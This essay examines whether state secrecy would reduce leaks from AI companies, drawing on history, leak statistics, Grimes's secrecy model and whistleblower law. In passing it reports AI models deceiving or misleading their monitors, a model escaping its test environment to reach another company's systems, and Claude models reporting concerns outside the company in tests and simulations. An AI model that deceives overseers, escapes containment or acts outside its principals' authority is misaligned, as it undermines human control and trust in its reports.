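The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called for transparency about OpenAI's monitoring tool, and legal scholars questioned whether it complied with California labour law, according to AIWI. Monitoring could also discourage the internal reports that companies say they want. An engineer who thinks the security team reads Slack may not ask colleagues there whether a test result looks worrying.

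The best response to leaks is to give staff a safe way to complain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection among their level 2 security measures, alongside disk encryption and training. Employees who trust an internal channel have less reason to call a reporter. Leaks might then fall because employees have fewer grievances, rather than because they are afraid. That depends on staff believing that the people who search for leakers cannot read their complaints.

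### Automated research and fewer insiders

AI companies are trying to automate much of their own research. If they succeed, a project that needs several hundred researchers today might need only a few dozen people to direct it. A company could vet and monitor so few people very closely, and pay them enough to put up with it. Far fewer people would know how a new model worked or what had gone wrong during its training.

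However, AI models might leak information themselves. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), from the AI Policy Network and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, advise government agencies and contractors to treat models with access to secrets as insider risks, and list whistleblowing among the harmful things such models could do. In tests Anthropic described in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes emailed the press or the authorities about apparent fraud when testers gave it email access and told it to act boldly. A company could cut its research models off from the internet, but a model that worked across several compartments might still reveal one team's secrets to another.

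Automation would leave fewer potential leakers, but each could reveal more. Someone directing a large group of AI agents might understand more of a project than a specialist on a 300-person team does now.

Many disclosures do not require research knowledge, as xAI's annotation workers showed. Automation would prevent such disclosures only if companies also automated the jobs of people who label data, handle complaints and negotiate contracts.

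### Secrets that have lasted

The cryptography talks that VandeHei described support the forecast, because the companies kept them secret for months even though their own results were not known to be classified. Google's November pause did not become public until 6 December, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). But this secret was fairly easy to keep, because even an employee who distrusted the NSA could see the harm in revealing a weakness too early. The same employee might feel differently about keeping quiet if managers planned to release a dangerous model.

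Aschenbrenner points to trading firms such as Jane Street as proof that private companies can keep valuable ideas secret. People at these firms told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet the firms stay ahead. Jane Street is a somewhat imperfect example, because two months before he published, it sued two former traders and their new employer, accusing them of stealing a lucrative strategy. The parties settled that December.

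Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre during the Second World War, is a more impressive example. At the peak, about 10,000 people worked there and at its outstations. The Official Secrets Act bound them to secrecy, and most knew only a small part of the operation. The British public did not learn how extensively their country had read Germany's Enigma messages until 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. Some of the staff had never told their husbands or wives what they did in the war.

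Bletchley's staff were helping to defeat Nazi Germany, and few had reason to think the public needed a warning. AI researchers who fear that their employer is building something dangerous would find secrecy a much greater strain. Bletchley also had a spy, John Cairncross, who passed decoded German messages to the Soviet Union.

American officials were similarly overconfident about the atomic bomb. In 1944 the Manhattan Project's internal history recorded the belief that investigators had stopped foreign spies from getting any substantial amount of information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Historical examples are therefore better evidence about leaks to the press, which are public, than about espionage. The Bletchley example suggests that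 strict secrecy can keep a story out of the newspapers for decades without keeping it from a foreign government.

Bletchley's successor, GCHQ, kept a mathematical secret for almost as long. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician there, devised what is now called RSA, a way for people to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ did not reveal his work until 1997. By then the method was protecting payments all over the internet, because three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found it independently in 1977 and published it.

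## The case that leaks will continue or grow

Few secret programmes were kept as secret as Bletchley Park. American agencies report dozens of suspected leaks to prosecutors in a typical year, even though the government vets the people who handle its secrets and can imprison them for leaking. The opposite forecast is that classified AI research would leak too, and that some features of the AI industry would make its secrets even harder to keep.

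### Leaks from people with clearances

When a US agency believes that someone has illegally disclosed classified information, it reports this to the Justice Department. This report is a *leak referral*, which officials call a "crimes report". In 1997 George Tenet, who was about to become head of the CIA, told senators that his agency filed them every week, as Aftergood (2012), in *Crimes Reports” and the Leak Referral Process*, recounts. The Justice Department has released these yearly totals for all agencies:

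| Year | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Referrals** | 44 | 33 | 41 | 46 | 55 | 41 | 18 | 38 | 120 | 88 | 71 | 55 |

Leak referrals for criminal investigation averaged 39 a year from 2009 to 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They tripled in 2017, President Trump's first year in office, and then fell. The Intercept's *Trump Administration Referred a Record Number of Leaks for Criminal Investigation* (2021) counts 55 referrals in only the first three quarters of 2020. But Mallory (2023), an information specialist at the Justice Department, wrote that 55 was the number for the calendar year.

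The number of leak referrals in Trump's second term is unknown, according to Gosztola's *The Leak Investigations Will Continue Until Morale Improves* (2026), although PolicyRisk says the Justice Department has to report to congressional committees on referrals at least every six months. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced two referrals in April 2025 and said a third was coming, according to Axios' *Gabbard says she's referred intel leaks to the DOJ* (2025). Such announcements can be a way to look tough on leakers. The law requires the director to tell Congress about a significant leak within seven days, but The Intercept (2025) reported that Gabbard appeared never to have done so.

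The number of leak referrals depends on how keen agencies are to report leaks as well as on how many leaks there are. The CIA, under Mike Pompeo, made 75 of the 120 referrals in 2017. It had opened a file on the leak in the same year for only 41% of them, compared with 93% of its referrals in the previous decade, according to The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump*. About 44 of its 2017 referrals were therefore cases opened in earlier years. Without them the total would have been about 76, still nearly twice the earlier average. David Laufman, who supervised the Justice Department's leak investigations at the time, told The Intercept that more of the referrals were too weak to investigate. Leaks probably increased in 2017, but they may not have come close to tripling.

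Referral counts are also a poor measure of how much information leaked. In 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing the hundreds of thousands of documents that Chelsea Manning had copied, yet agencies made only 33 referrals, fewer than in most years. The NSA made two on the day in June 2013 when the Guardian published its first story from Edward Snowden's files. Secrecy News' *Dozens of Leak Referrals Sent to DOJ Each Year* (2016) explains that the figures roughly track separate episodes, and an episode can involve one fact or a million files. The counts leave out accidental or trivial disclosures, which agencies don't refer, and leaks that agencies never notice.

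The figures show that clearances and the threat of prison have never stopped leaks completely. But more than four million Americans held clearances for much of this period, so a few dozen referrals a year could equally suggest that nearly all of them kept quiet. Nobody knows how many would have leaked without the threat.

Leakers have also had little reason to expect punishment. Agencies referred leaks to the Justice Department at least 334 times during Trump's first term. The Intercept reported that the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a database of incidents involving journalists, counted only eight people prosecuted for leaking to the press. *Can Technology Prevent Leaks* (2015), an essay by a law professor at Syracuse University, calls the expected penalty "vanishingly small". The Justice Department told Congress in 2010 that most referrals contained too little information to start an investigation,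 usually because the agency had not identified everyone with authorised access to the secret.

AI companies may be better at this than the agencies were. OpenAI reportedly has a special version of ChatGPT that produces that sort of list. If companies gave such lists to the FBI, a leaker of classified AI research might be much more likely to be prosecuted than the old figures suggest.

The government is also trying harder to catch leakers. Gosztola cites a count of 19 subpoenas and legal orders to journalists or news outlets since January 2025, mostly from leak investigations. Agencies have used polygraph tests to look for people who leaked unclassified information. In July 2026 the Pentagon and the Justice Department announced a joint task force to find and prosecute leakers, according to WMAL's *Hegseth* (2026).

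That October the FBI arrested a CIA contractor with a top-secret clearance. Prosecutors allege that he looked for secrets far outside his duties and gave them to a romantic partner who he knew intended to publish them, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). The partner was a journalist, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). If the allegations are true, neither the crackdown nor need-to-know rules prevented the leak. But the CIA did notice, and its referral led to the arrest.

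### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project tested secrecy under conditions no AI company could match. The United States was at war, the army ran the project, and some of its staff lived in closed towns. Its basic compartmentation rules limited people to the information their jobs required. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* calls the project one of the best-kept secrets of the war, and few people even at the top of government knew its purpose before the bombing of Hiroshima.

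Even so, the Manhattan Project's security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases in which information had reached unauthorized people, according to Secrecy News' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage. In 1943 they heard that Protestant ministers in the South were preaching about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press got much closer to the secret. It named Los Alamos, identified Robert Oppenheimer as its director and mentioned work on explosives, details that the Nuclear Museum also describes.

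A supporter of strict secrecy could fairly call this record a success. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of the 1,500 cases were careless talk, and almost nobody deliberately went to the press. Most readers of the Cleveland story could not have known what it meant.

The project did much worse against spies. Officials caught some early Soviet recruits and removed several suspects from sensitive work by drafting them into the army, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office. But they missed two physicists at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist who had come with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. He confessed in 1950 and served nine years of a 14-year sentence. Theodore Hall was about 19 when he contacted Soviet agents during a trip to New York in 1944. Neither man knew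 the other was a spy, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other.

The FBI identified Hall from decoded Soviet messages and questioned him in 1951, but he didn't confess. Prosecutors would have had to reveal the codebreaking in court, so they never charged him. The public didn't learn what he had done until the 1990s. Hall later said he had feared what might happen if the United States alone had the bomb.

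An AI researcher could reason similarly about a single company or government controlling superintelligence. Background checks would probably miss such a person, who might leak information to a newspaper as easily as to another country.

The official history attributes the project's secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers rather than to the threat of punishment. American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, before the army was involved. One of these papers showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead.

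AI researchers could also keep a secret voluntarily if they agreed with the reason for it. They might agree to hide a practical attack on the encryption that banks use, for example. The history is less encouraging for officials who want to hide a model's failed safety tests. Many researchers would think that other people needed to know about the failures, so secrecy would depend on punishments, which the project's officers considered less important.

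### Officials who benefit from leaks

Pozen argues that the US government punishes so few leakers because the executive branch tolerates leaks, which are useful to the people in charge. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to identify and that trials risk revealing more secrets. Pozen accepts both points but argues that the executive branch could stop far more leaks if it wanted to.

The argument depends on the difference between a leak and a *plant*, which is a disclosure that the leadership has approved. Officials often want to put information in the newspapers without taking responsibility for it. If every unnamed source were a plant, readers would treat such stories as propaganda. A steady supply of real leaks makes it hard for readers to tell which stories are plants, so the plants remain believable. Leaks also let officials pass information to colleagues in other agencies,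 and they reassure Congress and the press that the government can't hide everything.

Pozen's evidence is mostly about senior officials. In a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s, 42% of the current and former senior officials who replied said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press. A Senate committee counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986. When Pozen wrote, the government had brought only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in nearly a century, eight of them under President Obama.

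Sagar (2013), a political theorist then at Princeton, replied that nobody can judge whether this arrangement does more good than harm, because secrecy hides much of the damage that leaks do. His objection matters more to whether the government *should* tolerate leaks than to whether they will continue. Presidents can also change their minds about tolerating leaks, which is a harder problem for Pozen's theory. The current administration seems much less tolerant than the ones Pozen studied, at least of leaks that embarrass it.

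The theory fits AI companies only partly. Their executives also like to place stories anonymously, and rival factions inside a company can use reporters against each other. But a company has less need to tolerate leaks than a government does. It can dismiss a suspected leaker without a trial, as OpenAI did with Leopold Aschenbrenner, and it doesn't have to satisfy a legislature.

Pozen's argument applies more directly once a company shares its secrets with the government. A company that briefs the NSA, the Commerce Department and the White House gives its information to officials it can't monitor or fire. Those officials may disagree about whether to restrict a model, and a well-timed leak can help one side. Government sources have contributed to reports on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and on the use of Grok to monitor federal workers. The NSA's request for a pause in cryptography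 research also reached the press within weeks, though the anonymous sources may have worked for the companies.

Some AI secrets will therefore probably keep coming out, but they may not be the ones the public most needs to know. Senior officials leak to win arguments, and generally don't think of themselves as whistleblowers. They might reveal that the White House is angry with a company, or that a rival agency wants too much power. They would have less reason to reveal a safety failure they had helped to hide, and they might never hear about one the company had hidden from them.

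### Digital files and mobile staff

Peter Swire, a law professor who served on the panel that reviewed US surveillance after Snowden's disclosures, argues that secrets now have a shorter life. His 2015 paper, which he previewed in Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, borrows the idea of a half-life from radioactive decay. American agencies normally plan to keep classified documents secret for up to 25 years. Swire thinks that many important secrets will instead come out within a few years, or even months, for three reasons:

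- People can copy huge numbers of files and publish them online without persuading a newspaper to help. Outsiders can also piece together secrets from public data.
- Intelligence agencies depend on technical staff who may distrust secrecy and move often between jobs.
- Agencies now spy through the same phones and software that ordinary people use, so insiders have more reason to think the public should know.

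All three apply to AI companies to some extent. Their work is almost entirely digital, and hundreds of millions of people use their products. Outside researchers can test those products and sometimes discover what a company has not disclosed, even if all its staff honor their confidentiality agreements.

But digital systems also help investigators find leakers. Paul Rosenzweig, a former federal prosecutor, told The Intercept that computers record who opens or prints a document, while phones show where people have been. Daniel Ellsberg could photocopy 7,000 pages without leaving that kind of trail.

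The risk of being traced has not stopped all leaks. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) used internal Slack messages to describe OpenAI's politics. Whoever supplied them either did not expect OpenAI to find the source, despite press reports about its leak-tracing tool, or accepted the risk.

Nobody Swire spoke to in the intelligence agencies considered Snowden a whistleblower, while a leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that more than 90% of its staff did. This is thin evidence about culture, because the 90% figure was one person's estimate, made soon after Snowden had revealed that the NSA was collecting data from technology companies. The culture at AI companies may now be closer to that of the agencies, since many AI researchers worry about Chinese spies and the companies are hiring people from US intelligence. A clearance requirement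 would also drive away some of the people most opposed to secrecy.

The point about jobs is stronger. Swire cites the novelist Charles Stross's prediction that contractors who constantly change employers will feel little loyalty to any of them. The cybersecurity researcher Christopher Soghoian has found contractors listing the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn while looking for work. Snowden was a contractor, and so was the man the FBI arrested in October 2026.

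AI companies use contractors to label data, test models and run data centres. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, which supplies training data, had kept confidential documents about work for Meta, Google and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. The exposure was accidental, but a worker with a complaint could have sent a reporter the same link. A government project could insist on vetted contractors, though it would have to find enough of them. Companies could also keep outside workers away from their most advanced models, unless they need those workers for testing.

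Permanent staff move often too. California, where most of the leading companies are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. Researchers who change companies have to leave their files behind, but they still remember what they learned. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get xAI's trade secrets. OpenAI denied the accusation.

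Most of this knowledge goes to competitors, who don't want to publish it. Its spread still makes public leaks more likely, because more people learn each important fact, and a company can't fire someone who already works for a rival. Classification would reduce this effect, since people must keep government secrets even after they change jobs, and prosecutors can enforce that duty. Companies are also likely to respond to each new incident with stricter rules. After an alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI, researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

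### Staff who think everyone could die

The reason most specific to AI is that some of the people building it think it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks there is a more than 10% chance of this within a decade. Suppose an engineer agrees, and thinks that leaking a document would lower the risk by one hundredth of a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives on average, so a ten-year prison sentence would seem small to the engineer by comparison.

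Few people make decisions this way, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. The same leak could raise the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point if it helped a reckless competitor catch up or made governments race harder. This is why people who are very worried about AI often support strict security, as Aschenbrenner does. Others think they can do more good by keeping their jobs and arguing from the inside. The resignations of 2026 alarmed Congress but led to no federal law that autumn, so an engineer might also doubt that going to prison would achieve much.

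Still, one person can make a secret public. If 200 people know that a model tried to deceive its makers, the story may come out even if 199 of them stay silent. Vetting does not reliably identify the person who will leak. Nathan Laatsch, who worked in a division of the Defense Intelligence Agency that deals with insider threats, pleaded guilty to trying to share classified information with a foreign government, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*. He was allegedly disgruntled with the Trump administration. The FBI intercepted the material before any foreign government received it.

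The best-known forecast of a leak like this appears in a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and works more closely with the government:

1. In early 2027 OpenBrain restricts knowledge of its best model to a small group of staff and officials.
2. That spring most of the staff receive security clearances. Managers sideline or dismiss people whom they suspect of sympathising with AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers.
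3. Researchers later find evidence that a newer model, Agent-4, is deceiving them, and describe it in a memo.
4. In October someone leaks the memo to the press. The public is furious, and the government sets up a committee to oversee the company.

The committee must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario splits into two endings.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues thus expect a leak even after the company has tried to remove everyone likely to leak. This is plausible, because people who never cared much about AI safety could change their minds after reading such a memo. But the scenario includes no estimate of how likely the leak is. The leak is also convenient for the plot, since it brings in the committee whose decision separates the two endings. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth for the right to criticise OpenAI, and may expect more courage from other insiders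 than most of them have.

Some of the forecast came true early. The anonymous warnings about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic appeared in November 2026, 11 months before the fictional leak, and described models that misled the people monitoring them. But the published story contained no memo, so the companies could respond with general statements about safety that outsiders had no document to check against.

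## Where the forecasts part: how many people know, how likely each is to leak, and which leaks are lost

Much of the disagreement between these forecasts is over *N*, the number of people who know something worth leaking, and *p*, the chance that any one of them leaks it in a given year. If *p* is the same for everyone, the expected number of leaks in a year is *N* × *p*. If people also decide independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, because (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that nobody leaks.

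### A worked example

Suppose 2,000 people at a company know about its unreleased models, and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking in a year. The table shows what happens as the government and the company tighten security. The inputs are illustrative, and the changes in the first four rows are cumulative.

| | People who know | Chance that each leaks in a year | Expected leaks per year | Chance of at least one |
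|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 | 0.2% | 4 | 98% |
| Monitoring and the threat of prison cut *p* tenfold | 2,000 | 0.02% | 0.4 | 33% |
| Compartmentation cuts *N* tenfold | 200 | 0.02% | 0.04 | 4% |
| The company briefs 200 officials, who are as discreet as its staff | 400 | 0.02% | 0.08 | 8% |
| Same as above, but the officials leak as often as staff used to | 400 | 0.02% for staff, 0.2% for officials | 0.44 | 36% |

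In the last row, adding 200 leak-prone officials cancels the entire reduction in leak risk from compartmentation. Anyone forecasting how a partnership between the government and an AI company would affect leaks therefore needs to know who gains access to the secrets, as well as how many staff lose it.

The expected number of leaks can also fall sharply while at least one leak remains likely. At a company where 20,000 people know something, cutting *p* from 0.2% to 0.02% reduces expected leaks from 40 a year to four, but the chance of at least one is still 98%. A prediction of 90% fewer leaks and a prediction that the public will still hear something could therefore both be right. Aschenbrenner worries about a single theft of a model, and the plot of *AI 2027* needs only one leaked memo, so for both of them the chance of at least one leak matters more than the expected number.

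People do not decide independently whether to leak. Coxon's colleagues spoke up after he did, and more than two dozen sources contributed to the Axios story about unreleased models. If leaks come in clusters, a company with the same average number of leaks will have more years with none and a few years with many. The formula then overstates the chance of at least one leak in a given year.

### Grimes's estimate of how long secrets last

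The best-known attempt to measure *p* comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. David Robert Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come out long ago. In his model, if *N* stays constant, the chance that a secret has come out after *t* years is:

L(t) = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

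Here φ is the chance of at least one leak in a year, which Grimes treats as a steady rate of exposure. Because φ can't exceed 1, a secret's chance of coming out in its first year never exceeds 63% in this model, even if a million people know it. The two formulas give nearly the same answer when leaks are rare, but for the starting point in the table above, Grimes's gives about 63% instead of 98%.

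Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards.

| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00041% |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% |
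| Unreliable forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

He used the lowest figure, about four in a million, for his predictions. Even at that rate, no more than 1,257 people could share a secret for ten years with the chance of exposure below 5%.

Within a week of publication, critics in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) attacked the equations and the numbers Grimes had put into them. In March, his *Correction* (2016) replaced two equations. The originals multiplied the current rate of exposure by the time elapsed, which works only if the rate never changes. In one example, 5,000 people took part in a single event and then gradually died. The original equation had the chance that their secret had come out peaking at 38% after 29 years and then falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. The corrected equation adds up the rate over time,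 so the chance never falls. Grimes's main conclusions did not change, because they assumed a constant number of people. He used the same *p* to assess theories about Covid in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

The correction did not fix the inputs, which are the bigger problem. All three secrets came out. The sample cannot include secrets that people are still keeping, which makes people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. Grimes accepts that this might be so, but thinks he more than made up for it by choosing figures that favour the conspirators. For PRISM he counted every NSA employee, although far fewer would have known about the programme. If only 300 people knew, *p* would be 100 times higher. The starting date matters too. Grimes dated the FBI scandal from 1992, when a chemist there began writing to his superiors about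 it. If he had used 1932, when the laboratory opened, his estimate would have been more than ten times lower.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, replies that nobody knows how many secrets have survived, so nobody can tell whether these errors cancel out. Three very different cases are also a tiny sample, and Tuskegee was hardly a secret, since its doctors published their results in medical journals. Hagen's most useful objection is to Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly before he succeeded in exposing the Tuskegee study in 1972. A group of Black professionals had also sent an editorial about it to two national newspapers, and nothing happened. Grimes was therefore measuring the time until a leak that people took seriously, so the chance that somebody talks must be higher than he estimated.

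### A rough check against AI companies

Grimes's *p* is far too low for AI companies. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to a Reuters summary of a Financial Times story that cited two unnamed people. At four in a million, that workforce would produce one leak about every 54 years, but AIWI lists seven OpenAI cases in a single year.

Those cases also give a rough estimate of the real *p*. Two of the seven rely mainly on named critics or on interviews for a book. For four of the other five, AIWI gives the number of sources, which totals 16. If all 16 were different OpenAI employees, *p* would be about 0.36%. Some were probably outside testers or business partners, or the same person counted twice. If only eight were separate employees, *p* would be about 0.18%, still more than 400 times Grimes's figure. The true rate may well be higher, because OpenAI was smaller for most of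 that year and AIWI did not try to count gossip about products.

The Axios story provides a second check, since it had more than two dozen sources on OpenAI and Anthropic. Palazzolo put Anthropic's staff at around 3,000 in May 2026, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, which uses public professional data, put it at 4,747 that year. OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of the year. Depending on which numbers are right, the two companies employed between about 7,500 and 12,700 people. If all the sources worked there, about 0.2% to 0.3% of the staff contributed to this one story.

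These figures are not quite comparable with Grimes's. He estimated the chance that someone reveals one particular secret, while the check above counts people who revealed any of the hundreds of secrets a company like OpenAI has. An engineer with a 0.2% chance of telling a reporter something has a smaller chance of revealing a specific failed test, so the right *p* for a single secret is probably between Grimes's figure and these.

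Grimes thought that conspiracies last mainly because few people know about them, not because those people are unusually discreet. In the formula, cutting *N* tenfold reduces the chance of a leak almost exactly as much as cutting *p* tenfold. But *N* is much easier to control, because managers can count the people who know a secret and can't see how likely each one is to leak it. Reducing *N* can also raise *p*, however. Grimes considers a case in which conspirators who see others being removed panic and become more likely to talk. An AI company that dismissed its safety researchers would have fewer employees who knew its secrets, but it would also have angry former employees who still knew them and no longer had a job to lose.

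### Why the mix may change more than the number

The arithmetic so far assumes that all leaks are equal. A third forecast is that secrecy will modestly change the number of leaks but greatly change what they reveal.

Suppose three of the four leaks a year in the first row of the table are about business and one is about a dangerous model. If the government classifies work on the model and leaks about it fall by 90%, the total drops from 4 to 3.1, or by about 22%, but the public loses nine out of ten warnings. If officials who now know about the model add one leak a year about their own quarrels, the total rises to 4.1, and the company appears leakier than before.

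This argument depends mostly on what a leak is about. Governments classify things that look dangerous, and many safety failures involve such things. A test showing that a model can break encryption or escape its controls is a warning to the public, but a security agency would also want to hide it. Agencies are unlikely to classify a product launch, a delayed data centre or a feud between executives.

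Motives may have the same effect. An engineer who warns the public about a failed test takes all the personal risk and gets only a tiny share of the benefit. The engineer has probably already complained to managers, as most of AIWI's named whistleblowers had, and so would be an obvious suspect. A vague public resignation would be safer. A conscientious person may also take a promise of secrecy seriously and worry that the leak would help someone build a weapon.

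A spy has less reason to be put off by new rules. Stealing secrets for a foreign government is already a serious crime, and the government that receives them wants to keep the theft quiet. OpenAI's reported leak-tracing tool needs a published article to start from, and spying doesn't normally lead to one. Secrecy would still reduce espionage, but mainly because compartments and locked rooms would limit what spies can reach.

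Well-placed officials are also in a stronger position than the engineer because, as Pozen argues, their superiors often find leaks useful. The company's leaders can release unclassified information whenever it suits them. They could tell reporters that a model is so powerful that the government has stepped in, which might impress investors, without mentioning the test it failed. If the model's capabilities were classified, an executive who described them would risk prosecution too, but a vague hint would be hard to prosecute.

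A good objection to this account of motives is that people who act from conscience may be the hardest to deter, as Ellsberg, Manning and Winner were. Someone who gossips about a product launch gains very little from it and might stop as soon as the company began reading staff messages. Stricter monitoring of everyone could therefore stop the gossip first, so that warnings made up a higher proportion of the remaining leaks. Nobody has good data on which effect is larger. The argument from subject matter is safer because it holds even if engineers and officials are equally brave.

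If insiders could no longer take documents with them, warnings could become less convincing even if they did not become rarer. Hagen points out that the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney had revealed relevant information before Snowden did, with little effect. Snowden supplied proof, though documents are not always enough. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician who described the company's cooperation with the NSA in 2006, had AT&T's own papers, but Congress still did little about the programme.

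This third forecast would be wrong if people with clearances kept giving reporters documents about dangerous models while stories about business and official quarrels mostly stopped. It would also look weaker if prosecutors regularly charged senior officials and executives who leaked for advantage, because they would then have as much to fear as the engineer.

### AI systems as sources

If companies automate much of their research, fewer people will know each secret, but AI systems will have access to nearly all of them. Some of those systems might report wrongdoing themselves. *‘This is AI out of control’* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) describes a simulation, published by Anthropic in July 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude model helped a fictional employee take a safety concern outside the company after management dismissed it.

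A company might run 10,000 copies of a model, but they all have the same weights and would tend to react to the same evidence in similar ways. A leak forecast should therefore count them in *N* as closer to one employee than to 10,000.

A company also has far more control over a model's *p* than over a person's. It can put the model through hundreds of invented scandals, see what it does and retrain it. Anthropic called the behaviour in its simulation misaligned and said researchers should find ways to reduce it. Besides protecting themselves, companies have a good reason to do this, which is to prevent false accusations. A model that handled a million tasks a day and wrongly reported a crime in one in a million of them would make one false accusation a day on average. A reporter who received such a message would struggle to tell a real scandal from a malfunction.

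AI systems are more likely to affect leaks through the records they leave than by reporting wrongdoing themselves. An AI agent that runs an experiment usually leaves a written log of what it did, whereas two researchers can discuss a bad result over lunch and leave no record. A person who decided to leak might therefore have better evidence to take, if the company gave them access to the logs.

### Tests for the next two years

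Several things that outsiders can observe by the end of 2028 would help to separate the three forecasts.

| What to observe | If leaks decline | If leaks continue or grow | If the mix changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised disclosures per 1,000 employees | Fall sharply | Stay level or rise | Change modestly |
| Share of disclosures that concern dangerous models or failed tests | No clear change | Stays level or rises | Falls |
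| Reporters' access to internal documents | Becomes rare on every subject | Remains common | Becomes rare on safety but not on business or politics |
| Companies with a lot of classified work, compared with those that have little | Fewer leaks of every kind | Little difference | Fewer warnings but as much gossip |
| Alarmed resignations that reveal no evidence | Fall, as vetting screens out critics | Continue alongside documented leaks | Rise as documented warnings fall |

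The comparison between companies is probably the most informative, because press interest in AI and public fear of it will affect all of them. It is imperfect, though, because companies that accept classified work may attract more discreet people.

Counting leaks per employee matters because the companies are growing so fast. If OpenAI went from 4,500 people to 8,000 and *p* stayed the same, it would have 78% more leaks. A stock-market listing could also distort the figures. Anthropic (2026) filed for one in October. Listed companies have to publish their accounts and main business risks, so reporters could get some of what insiders now tell them from public filings. Commercial leaks from Anthropic might then fall for reasons unrelated to state secrecy. That would raise the share of its leaks that concern safety, and could hide the change that the third forecast predicts.

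Someone would also have to count leaks in the same way every year, which nobody has yet done for AI companies. Court cases and official inquiries could reveal some of the secrets that never leaked. If they revealed 20 serious incidents from 2027, and newspapers had already reported five of them from inside sources, then about a quarter had leaked. The sample would be biased toward incidents that leaked, because leaks often cause lawsuits and inquiries, but it would include some of the kept secrets that Grimes had to leave out.

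Over two years, only a large change in the number of leaks at a single company would be detectable. A company that averages four leaks a year would have four or fewer in two years about 10% of the time by luck, so a halving would be weak evidence of a real change. It would have one or none only about 0.3% of the time by luck, so a tenfold fall would be fairly obvious. Warnings about dangerous models are rarer than leaks in general. A company that averages one a year has about a 14% chance of producing none in two years even if nothing has changed, so researchers would need to combine figures from several companies before concluding that the warnings had stopped.

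## What protects staff of private AI companies

Laws that protect staff who warn a regulator can prevent some leaks. In the United States, most whistleblower laws that cover private companies protect only people who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers of AI involve no lawbreaking.

### Dangers that break no law

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Private employees have no general equivalent. Congress has protected them one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time, often after a disaster. For example, it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after an accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron. That act may protect staff of listed companies with AI products who report shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's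 *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives an example of who this leaves exposed. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have stopped OpenAI from firing them. To be protected, the employee would probably have had to name a law that the company was breaking.

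State law provides some of the missing protection. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any industry who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager. But it does not cover contractors or people who report a danger that breaks no law, as the legal research group LawAI explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

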